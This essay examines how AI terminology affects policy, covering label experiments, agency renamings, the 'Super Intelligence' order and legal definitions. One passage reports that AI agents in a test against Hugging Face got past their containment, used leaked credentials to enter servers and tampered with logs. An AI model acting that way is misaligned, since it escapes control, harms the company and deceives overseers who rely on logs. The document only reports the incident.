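Those experiments varied the noun, but much of the policy debate is about adjectives. The philosophers who want to abolish the term "trustworthy AI" knew of no experiment on how people understand it, but Dorsch and Deroy (2024) report one in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. They gave 478 people a short text, attributed to AI experts, on what makes AI either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The participants then read three stories about AI that helps with planning a journey, parking and steering. The stories were identical except for the label and words derived from it.

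Dorsch and Deroy predicted that people would hold "trustworthy" AI less accountable than "reliable" AI and blame it less, but they found almost no difference. On a five-point scale, average blame was 3.50 for "trustworthy" AI and 3.52 for "reliable" AI. The label also had no significant effect on people's confidence in driving with the system, their intention to use it or their overall acceptance of it.

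It did affect answers to two of eight questions about automotive AI in general. People in the "trustworthy" group were more inclined to say that learning to use it would be easy, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not remain significant after a standard correction for asking eight questions. They were also more inclined to agree that such systems "care about our well-being". This result was stronger (p = 0.003), with the odds of a higher rating about 1.6 times as great.

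Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the finding about care may reflect participants repeating what they had just read, since the text defining trustworthy AI said that it should care about ethical norms. The finding may therefore not support the philosophers' fear that the word "trustworthy" makes machines sound human. The experiment would have needed a group that saw "trustworthy" with the definition of "reliable" to separate the effect of the word from that of its definition. It also had no group without a label, so it can't show whether both adjectives raise trust equally or neither affects it.

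Dorsch and Deroy conclude that companies and policymakers would lose nothing by switching to "reliable". This is reasonable for driver assistance, where the labels had similar effects. But the same evidence implies that switching would bring little benefit, at least in how people assign blame.

### Describing AI as if it were human

Many critics object to phrases such as "the model thinks" because they expect this language to make readers overestimate the technology. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and 16 imaginary products, arranged in pairs of similar products, such as two legal advisers. They randomly gave one product in each pair a human-like description and the other a plainer one, then asked participants which they would trust more. Across both rounds, participants chose the product with the human-like description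 51% of the time when thinking of their own use, which is consistent with chance.

Participants chose personal assistants and recommendation systems more often when they were described in human-like terms. For both products, the preference appeared when Inie and colleagues combined rounds that used different kinds of human-like language, which suggests that the product mattered more than the kind of wording. Forcing people to choose between two different products may have hidden small effects of wording. Some participants said they picked the less dangerous of two products they distrusted, such as a self-driving vehicle that carries goods rather than people.

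In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer, more realistic texts. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed US residents before and after giving them seven or eight pages of edited articles, and analysed 815 responses. The articles covered either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the language-model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

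For each question, the researchers compared how far opinions moved:

effect of the wording = (change after the human-like version) − (change after the plain version).

For example, if agreement that people may lose control of AI rose by 0.3 points after the human-like version and 0.2 after the plain one, the effect would be 0.1 points. They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can be evidence that a word makes little or no difference.

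With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included views on who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works.

Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single reading could change opinions at all. Afterwards, these readers took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning that the data were about 37 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. The result on testing is less secure, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading and always came in the same order, so the later ones may have attracted more sceptical answers.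 The question about society was the same both times, so that result doesn't have this problem.

Langer and colleagues found that a name can matter a lot, while the two studies of human-like wording found little effect. The difference may come from how much other information people had. Chris's story takes a few sentences and gives no details of the technology, so the name is nearly the only clue to what is judging him. A single word would have much less influence on people who had also read eight pages of explanation. If so, terminology matters most in headlines, product labels and the titles of laws. Langer and colleagues speculate, for instance, that the European guidelines would have attracted less attention as "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Computer Programs". Nobody has tested that, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the amount of information explains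 their different results.

### An experiment with officials

All of these experiments recorded the opinions of people recruited online, for whom nothing depended on the answer. Legislators and inspectors have legal advice, time to read definitions, and companies arguing with them about what the words mean. These differences could weaken the effect of a word or, where a legal duty depends on the word, make the effect much stronger. The four raters who classified the AI Act's requirements did a more realistic task, but they all read the same text, so their disagreements can't show what a different definition would have changed.

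A better experiment would give inspectors and government buyers the same rule, which requires every AI system to pass a robustness test before use, but different definitions of AI. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive a human-type definition and the other half the OECD's. Each official would read the same dozen case files, including a number-plate reader, a chatbot, a spreadsheet that ranks benefit claims and the fracture classifier, and decide whether the rule applies and what evidence to demand from the supplier.

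The researchers would compare which systems each group said the rule covered and how often officials in the same group agreed. If 80% of officials said the rule covered the number-plate reader under one definition and 60% said so under the other, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The experiment could also vary the rule's title independently of the definition, calling it a "safety" rule for half of each group and a "trustworthiness" rule for the other half. That would avoid the problem in Dorsch and Deroy's study, where the label and the definition changed together.

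Drafting is harder to study because few people write laws. Small teams of legislative drafters could each write a rule for the same policy goal, starting from one definition or the other. Lawyers who didn't know which definition a team had received would then apply the finished rules to the case files. A team might repair a poor definition by adding exceptions or examples, and the starting definition would then matter less than critics fear. With only a handful of teams, one skilled drafter could affect the results more than the definition does, so researchers would need to repeat the exercise in several countries before relying on the result.

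## What happened when official terms were changed

Since 2025, the British and American governments have changed several of their official AI terms. Officials usually announced new priorities at the same time, so none of these changes resembled an experiment on the effect of wording alone.

| Change | Who decided | Reason given | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Peter Kyle, then technology secretary | To reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications | A new team on criminal misuse, and no focus on bias or free speech |
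| NIST removes "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with research partners, March 2025 | NIST | To support "human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | Some research tasks disappear from the agreement |
| The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | To stop regulation from holding back innovation | New duties to assess foreign AI and oppose foreign regulation |
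| "Artificial intelligence" becomes "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, September 2026 | President Trump | "Artificial" makes the technology sound fake | An accord with AI companies and a new task force |

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its press notice, the government gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government did not announce a change to the institute's budget in the notice, and Kyle said its work would stay the same.

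Kyle was mostly right, because the institute had already moved in this direction. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things it might test for. But the first results it published on leading language models, in May 2024, left out bias and covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and whether users could get around the models' safeguards. Nine months later, the announcement that removed "safety" from the institute's name made that exclusion explicit.

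The new name is also a poor guide to the institute's work. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. This is safety research if, as Lin and colleagues propose, safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attacks. Someone who knew only the institute's name might think Britain had stopped funding such research.

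The Biden administration had founded the American institute, part of NIST, at about the same time as the British one. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick presented the new name as a break with the past, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept voluntary agreements with companies and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had already signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that November it had set up a task force with defence, energy and security agencies to test models for national-security risks.

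He also gave the centre the new duties of assessing foreign AI systems, including for covert influence, and arguing against foreign rules that burden American companies. That autumn, the centre published a report that compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones and measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The new duties explain that report better than the new name does, since an "AI Safety Institute" with the same instructions could have written it.

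The order of events also suggests that the new name reflected a policy change already under way. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute's director left in February, NIST rewrote its agreement with research partners in March, and the institute kept its old name until June.

### NIST's agreement with its research partners

The partners were companies, universities and other organisations that contributed to the institute's research as members of its consortium. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *WIRED* that NIST had sent them a new version of their agreement. The old version had listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members, and had encouraged work on the problem of models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. NIST removed all of this, along with work on labelling AI-generated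 content and tracing its origin, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

That phrase gives "bias" another meaning besides a number in a neural network, discrimination against a group, and an official's lack of impartiality. A researcher might test for ideological bias by checking whether a chatbot treats politicians from two parties alike. The result wouldn't show whether the fracture classifier misses more fractures in Black patients.

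Of the four changes, this one is the most likely to have affected research directly, because members could use the text to decide what to offer. If a university had planned to study the classifier's errors by ethnic group, a study that plainly fit the old agreement, it might now drop the study or offer it as a test of "accuracy across patient groups". If many members renamed their studies this way, a count of the word "fairness" would wrongly show a decline in research.

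Even here, any change in members' work may not be due to the new wording. NIST removed tasks as well as labels, and its new wording closely follows an order that Trump signed in January 2025, which called for AI free from ideological bias and for policies that promote human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The agreement did not control any grants, since US law does not let agencies pay outside partners under agreements of this type. Knight's report is good evidence of what NIST asked for, but not of what members then did.

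The White House later proposed a similar change to a much more widely used document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, whose terms the Georgetown researchers had counted. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

Trump proposed a new term for AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. By 24 September, the State Department was already telling diplomats to say "SI", as Euronews reported in *'Artificial' is out* (2026). Five days later, Trump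 signed the order telling US agencies to use the new term, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which cites no consultation other than the poll.

It requires executive departments and agencies to use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argues that "artificial intelligence" understates what today's frontier systems do, because they do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

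The definition covers far more than frontier systems, however, because the order borrows federal law's existing definition of AI. That law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives set by people. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, such systems also perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. The fracture classifier fits this description, and a spam filter probably does too. A federal veterans' hospital that followed the order would have to call the classifier "Super Intelligence" in its reports.

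"Superintelligence" also had an established meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the signing. One of Giella's sources, the head of an AI company, defines it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". The industry normally writes it as one word, while the official term is two capitalised words. The two forms sound the same, and writers easily mix them up. For example, the official term appears as one word in the introduction to Dickey's legal analysis, *AI by any other name?*.

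This could cause misunderstandings. In the week that Giella was writing, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If Congress passed a ban using the definition in Trump's order, the ban would cover the fracture classifier, which Sanders presumably did not intend. A careful drafter would avoid this by writing a separate definition. But a member of the public who heard that a hospital had bought "super intelligence" would have no definition to consult, and might expect software that outperforms any doctor.

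### How far the order reaches

The order does not change any statute. Dickey, a lawyer who specialises in AI, explains that it applies only as far as the law permits and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the statutes that refer to AI. Trump had renamed the Department of Defense in much the same way a year earlier. The department now uses the name Department of War in public, but only Congress can change its legal name.

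Dickey sees managing two vocabularies as the main problem for companies. The fracture classifier's supplier might find "SI" in a letter from a federal agency and "AI" in its contract, in state law and in a customer's questionnaire. At present, the federal letter and the federal statute refer to the same systems. If Congress later defined "super intelligence" more narrowly, perhaps to cover only the most capable models, readers would have to check the date of every federal document to know what "SI" meant in it.

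Agencies have mostly complied, but their documents are inconsistent. In October, the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but kept the old words in legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Yet Giella found that a department web page about Pax Silica, a supply chain initiative, introduced it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, but half of the 12 projects listed for its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Even the White House web page with the order had a menu link called "Lead the World in AI".

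Replacing the words takes staff time. Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) describes internal documents and recordings of meetings at NASA, which show the agency changing its digital systems as well as its communications. Senior officials pressed for faster progress, and some employees were concerned. This is the clearest practical effect of the order so far, though it is on office work rather than on how agencies build, buy or test AI.

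Other politicians have refused to adopt the term. The day after Trump signed, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superhuman ability. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Because the choice of term now shows which side a speaker is on, the new one is unlikely to become part of a shared technical vocabulary.

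### Separating a new word from a new policy

If an institute publishes less on bias after changing its name, the drop doesn't show that the name mattered, because the minister who changed it may also have told the institute to stop studying bias. It helps to know whether the work had started to change before the renaming, and whether the minister could have given the same instruction under the old name. By these tests, when officials renamed the British and American institutes, they mostly announced changes they had already made or were making by other means. NIST's new agreement is a mixed case, because its words were also instructions.

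The "Super Intelligence" order is different because its definition covers exactly the same systems as before, which in principle makes it the best case for studying the effect of a word by itself. But it, too, coincided with other government actions. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the White House also unveiled an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them. Within a week, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Both the accord and the force could have done the same things with "AI" in their names.

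California's refusal allows a better comparison than looking only at federal agencies before and after. Krafft and colleagues had found that city employees often don't think of number-plate readers as AI, and officials may be even less likely to think of them as "Super Intelligence". Suppose federal agencies list 200 AI systems in the year before the order and 150 in the year after, a fall of 25%, while California's agencies go from 100 to 95, a fall of 5%. Then:

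estimated effect of the word = (federal change) − (California change) = −25% − (−5%) = −20 percentage points.

These figures are invented. The estimate would be right only if the two governments' lists would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is doubtful because their leaders disagree about many things besides terminology. A researcher could strengthen the comparison by checking whether the missing systems were mainly ones that don't seem "super", such as number-plate readers, and whether agencies that adopted the term early were also early to stop listing them.

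A word can affect research when someone uses it to sort documents. In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that staff at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US university research, were searching active grants for words associated with diversity programmes and flagging matches for review. The list reportedly included forms of "bias". A search of this kind can't distinguish a study of racial bias from one of "inductive bias" in a learning algorithm, so a grant's wording could lead to a review even if its subject was unrelated to the policy.

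### The missing military vocabulary

*The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) is about terms that were never settled, unlike the one in the "Super Intelligence" order, which already fairly was. Warner and Romansky argue that a lack of shared definitions and reliable data hinders the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. They believe common terms would help governments, armed forces and researchers work together, and databases such as AIMID would make military AI more transparent.

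Inconsistent definitions could plausibly make data hard to compare. If one country recorded a targeting program as an autonomous weapon because it selects targets, and another recorded the same program as "decision support" because an officer approves each strike, combining their records would not show how common such programs are. A shared definition would fix that without requiring either country to change how it fights.

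A summary of the argument on an Australian air force website presents it as the opinion of experts. The summary gives no example of an accident, failed negotiation or cancelled project that a common definition would have prevented, and it doesn't compare the lack of definitions with other obstacles such as secrecy. Missing definitions and missing data are also separate problems, since two armed forces could agree on every term and still refuse to share their records.

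Some of the disagreement over terms is probably about policy rather than wording. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, China proposed a definition under which such a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once launched. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would prohibit very little. Countries that preferred a broader definition understood China's but disagreed with it about which weapons to restrict, and a shared glossary could not have settled that.

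### The case against industry jargon

Warner and Romansky want people to agree on terms, but researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada think people have already accepted too many. In a study in the journal *AI and Ethics*, they accuse the AI industry of using vague and misleading language to shape public opinion, hide harm and avoid scrutiny. They call this "glosslighting", a combination of "glossary" and "gaslighting". Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) presents the argument by classifying terms according to the harm they are supposed to do. The table lists some of these terms, each with a reply a defender could make.

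| Terms | Harm that the researchers see | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination", "co-pilot", "agentic AI" | Draws attention away from the causes of AI behaviour and the people and companies behind it | A court can hold a company responsible for an error, whatever people call it |
| "The cloud", "data mining", "scaling" | Hides environmental and social costs | To specialists, "scaling" means using more data and computing power, which is where much of the cost comes from |
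| "Superintelligence", "AGI", "existential risk" | Distracts from present problems | People who expect or fear these things need words for them |
| "Responsible AI", "ethical AI", "open AI" | Makes companies look trustworthy, or power look widely shared | Some policies attach specific duties to "responsible AI" |
| "Bias", "deep learning", "data subjects" | Makes problems look purely technical or too complex to discuss | European privacy law gives "data subjects" rights against companies |

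The classification shows how each term could mislead, but doesn't measure how often it does. One of the researchers, Nicholas Vincent, says that people misunderstand what AI systems do and that the problem has got worse over time. Testing that would take repeated surveys asking people to explain what they think the systems do. Vincent also calls the language of AI "intentionally confusing". Because this is a claim about motives, evidence for it would have to come from the people who chose the words, for example from internal marketing documents.

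Many of the terms did not come from industry. Philosophers popularised "existential risk", lawyers use "data subject", and critics of AI companies have used "bias" for years. According to Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), even "artificial intelligence" was coined by academics. John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it in 1955 to win funding for a summer workshop and to distinguish their project from cybernetics, an older field. This supports the suspicion that people choose technical names partly for marketing. It does not support the idea that companies are mainly to blame, though they can still benefit from misleading words they did not invent.

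The experiments on wording give the critics limited support. Hou et al. and Inie et al. found that human-like descriptions had little effect, which counts against the strongest fears about words such as "co-pilot". But neither study tested whether "the cloud" makes people forget about electricity use, or whether "ethical AI" makes them trust a company.

Technical shorthand often becomes harmless with use. People say a computer has "memory" or a "virus" without taking the words literally. Specialists also save time with short names for complicated things, and can state a definition when precision matters. The critics have a better case when a term reaches people who have no definition and little other information, as in the experiment where "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" received quite different ratings for the same short story.

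Following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Sinha calls "hallucination" a category mistake because the word implies that a language model normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. In Sinha's account, the model predicts likely text in exactly the same way whether its answer is true or false. But "predicting likely text" is also an incomplete description, because it applies equally to errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question and errors that persist. Developers need to tell these apart, as Kim and colleagues did.

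Removing a metaphor doesn't always make an event less worrying. Sinha criticises reporters for writing about "rogue agency" after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In Sinha's plainer description, the agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, used leaked credentials to enter the company's servers and tampered with logs. Either version would alarm a security team, but the plain one would be more useful because the team could check the credentials and the logs.

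## Whether precise terms or practical results should come first

Much of the dispute over whether to settle terms first arises because people have different tasks in mind. Hugging Face's security staff could look for leaked credentials without first deciding whether the AI agents that attacked the company had "gone rogue". But comparing two products or enforcing a law is harder when people use the same word for different things.

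### The case for precision

Without a shared definition of "robustness", a buyer can't compare two suppliers' claims that their fracture classifiers are robust. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by a British research programme and a European partner association, lists the lack of universally accepted definitions of trustworthiness among the obstacles to consistent evaluation. The paper draws on earlier projects and a workshop in April 2025, so its claim is the judgement of experienced people rather than a measurement.

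Laws need precise terms because people have to know what the law requires of them. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) cites a 1926 US Supreme Court ruling that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. If a regulator fined a hospital because its software wasn't "robust" enough, and the law didn't define the term, the hospital could fairly object that it couldn't tell what the law required.

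Shared terms could also prevent duplicated work. A team that searches only for "safety" could miss studies of how safety filters affect speakers of African American English, and repeat them. It is unclear how much research is repeated for this reason.

### The case for results

People can often fix a failure without agreeing on its name. If the fracture classifier misses fractures in images from one scanner, an engineer may call this a lack of robustness, and an ethicist may call it unfair because the scanner serves a poor district. The hospital can immediately stop using the classifier with that scanner, without settling which term to use.

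Definitions also improve as people learn more. A decade ago, "AI security" mainly meant protecting classifiers from deceptive inputs and poisoned training data. It now includes protecting the parameters of large models from theft and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Priorities*). A definition fixed in 2016 would probably have left out much of what the field now does.

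Arguing about words takes time that people could spend on other work. RAi UK reports broad agreement on principles such as transparency, fairness and robustness, but many practical obstacles to applying them. Audits are expensive, and a better definition of "trustworthy" wouldn't make them cheaper. General-purpose toolkits often don't meet the certification requirements of high-stakes sectors, and many organisations deploy AI without a clear plan for checking it afterwards.

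Some of these practical obstacles are partly about definitions, though. The same white paper says that translating regulation into requirements for programmers invites ambiguity, and a supplier can't commission an audit until someone has decided what the auditor should check. Whether to settle a definition first therefore depends on whether the next piece of work needs it. An engineer can switch off a faulty classifier without an agreed definition, but an auditor needs one to assess it.

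### How one group of experts ranked terminology

Gekker and colleagues, from the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, asked experts which projects would do most for AI security. Clarifying the field's language ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. More than 20 experts took part, though in different roles.

Interviews with five experts helped the researchers draw up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The researchers converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, averaged them, and calculated:

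cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

This formula favours cheap and neglected projects. The top-ranked project, an online hub of security resources, had an average importance of only 8.75. Terminology averaged 15.20, compared with 35.20 for the tenth most important project and 46.89 for the most important, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

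The conversion also gives heavy weight to anyone who awards a 5. The published average and spread for terminology fit only one set of ratings, in which ten people gave one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. The single 5 supplied 100 of the 152 points. If that person had chosen 4, the cost-effectiveness score would have fallen from 0.51 to about 0.21, and terminology would have dropped out of the top ten by raw score. If one of the people who chose 4 had chosen 5, the score would have risen to about 0.81, putting terminology sixth. (Its raw score put it tenth, but it appears ninth in the published cost-effectiveness list because the researchers left out an auditing project they had already included under importance.) The ranking is therefore weak evidence of what security experts in general think about terminology.

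The paper discloses several commercial interests. Irregular sells security testing, evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of its co-founders, who hold shares in the company, co-wrote the paper, as did a co-founder of Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Both companies could profit from some of the recommendations, so RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with these interests in mind. None of the interests directly concerns terminology. They matter more for some of the projects ranked above it, such as specifications for security testing, and any bias towards those projects would have lowered terminology's ranking.

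The paper's chapter on terminology proposes surveys of how people use the terms, tests of whether new definitions improve understanding, and a glossary that records competing meanings. It recommends starting with confusions that have serious consequences. It also warns that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences in approach, and advises recording real disagreements instead of trying to define them away. The chapter predicts that even partial agreement on terms would greatly improve coordination with modest effort, but gives no example of this.

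### Agreeing on actions without agreeing on theory

Lawyers call an agreement "incompletely theorised" when people accept the same decision for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements to researchers divided over whether to focus on AI's present harms or its possible future ones. They are suited to cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect the next election and the other to keep society capable of making sound decisions about more powerful AI. The standard precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies accepted.

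Stix and Maas believe that a united research community has more influence on policy. They cite the bitter public debate over nanotechnology in 2003, which reduced the subject to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting them, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference set shared standards for genetic engineering. With only three chosen examples, it is hard to tell whether unity produced the influence. The scientists who opposed missile defences may have both agreed with one another and persuaded governments because they had a good argument.

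Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out where the parties' reasons diverge. It can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The greatest danger is that people agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", and have nothing definite to carry out. Stix and Maas want agreement on something concrete instead, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

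Their proposal therefore needs precise language only for the action. Two groups could leave "safety" undefined and still agree that a company must run three tests before releasing a model. They would have to define the tests and what counts as a release, and decide what happens if the model fails.

### Two cases from November 2026

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "not a safe AI company". The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days, according to their newsletter *AISN #86*.

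People with such different aims probably didn't all mean the same thing by "safe". A safety researcher might mean that the company is taking an unacceptable risk of losing control of its models. An accelerationist might instead object that the company's warnings encourage regulation. Without the word, they could still agree on a more specific complaint in the statement, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A company could resolve that inconsistency by slowing down or by dropping the warnings, and some signatories would presumably welcome the first but strongly object to the second.

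This does not yet meet Stix and Maas's standard for an agreement on action. It may still have been worth making, because opponents who share a judgement attract attention that neither side would get alone. But a legislator who wanted to respond would need another document specifying what Anthropic or its regulators should do.

The other case involves governments. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this did not appear in any written statement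 from the talks.

Bessent's version is closer to an action, but the two armed forces could apply it differently. One might require an officer to approve every strike. The other might let an officer approve a list of targets in advance and leave the rest to software. Both could truthfully claim that a human was involved. "Joint guardrails" is even vaguer, since it could refer to export rules, safety tests or a telephone line.

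The two governments had already found a better candidate, a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported after an earlier summit in September that the US had announced one. Washington and Beijing could use it without agreeing on a theory of AI risk, but they would have to agree on which events to report. A channel for "serious incidents" could go unused during a crisis if each side waited for an event it considered serious.

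### Sharing records instead of concepts

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies how people with very different aims built up a natural history museum in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to understand how the environment affects the distribution and evolution of species. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife and enjoyed the camping trips, while trappers wanted to be paid. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation."

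They call the things these groups shared "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. On the map of California, for example, collectors filled the outline with trails and campsites, while biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones.

"Trustworthy AI" resembles a boundary object in that engineers, lawyers and ethicists all recognise the phrase and use it differently, but the phrase alone doesn't give them shared working rules. Grinnell's museum had such rules. Collectors had to record where and when they caught each animal, and in what habitat, in a standard format. They didn't have to know any evolutionary theory, and people remained free to disagree about what the specimens showed. In a later article, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star objected that many people who borrowed the idea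 of boundary objects had concentrated on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the model, including the working arrangements.

A closer equivalent in AI would be a common form for reporting failures. For each missed fracture, the hospital could record the software version, the scanner, the output, the patient's age and ethnic group, and what a doctor later found. An engineer could use the forms to look for problems after a change of scanner, and an ethicist could use them to compare groups of patients. They would not need to agree on whether the failure was about robustness or fairness.

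People who use a form can still disagree about concepts, because someone has to choose the questions. If the form doesn't ask for the patient's ethnic group, nobody can use it to find racial disparities. Someone also has to get people to fill it in. Grinnell could refuse sloppy specimens from collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition, and he had the support of a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander. AI companies don't answer to a director like Grinnell, and they may prefer to keep their failures private.

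### Naming the risk instead of "AI"

Schuett proposes leaving the term "AI" out of the part of a law that determines which systems it covers. According to Schuett, existing definitions of AI do badly on most of the requirements for a legal definition, which Maas's review also lists. The definitions cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goals could also exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car.

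Instead, lawmakers would name the source of the risk, which could be a technique, a use, a capability or a combination of them. Schuett's example is a rule for facial-recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). In a version of the paper revised after the EU published its draft AI Act in 2021, Schuett argues that the draft already worked largely this way, because its definition of AI was an "empty shell" and the lists of techniques and high-risk uses in its annexes determined what it covered.

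Rules that name a use seem more promising than rules that name a technique. The police could avoid Schuett's example rule by buying a system trained in some other way, but a rule on all software that identifies people by their faces would still cover them. That rule would also still apply after changes in official vocabulary, including the US government's switch to "Super Intelligence".

Uses are harder to list for a language model that can do thousands of tasks. For very advanced systems, Schuett suggests naming dangerous capabilities and gives "recursive self-improvement" as an example, defined as an agent's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. But a chess program that gets better by playing against itself fits that definition, so the definition again includes too much. Naming the risk also determines only which systems a law covers. The EU lists high-risk uses in some detail,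 yet Article 15 requires those systems to be "robust" without defining the word.

### What two other fields gained

Climate scientists and engineers of dependable computers both standardised their terms long before most AI researchers considered doing so. The engineers wanted terms that specialists could use with one another, while the climate scientists needed ones that governments and the public would understand, which proved much harder.

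The engineers' most useful distinction is probably between a fault, an error and a failure. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the incorrect state that may lead to it, and a fault as the cause of the error. In the fracture classifier, a batch of mislabelled training images could be the fault, a wrong internal score the error, and a report that misses a fracture the failure. The distinction helps people choose a remedy. The supplier can remove the fault by correcting the labels, while the hospital can tolerate it by having a radiologist check doubtful scores before the error causes a failure.

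Avižienis and colleagues also classify faults by eight criteria, including whether someone caused them deliberately. In principle this gives 256 combinations, but they identified only 31 as likely, which is few enough for a reviewer to work through.

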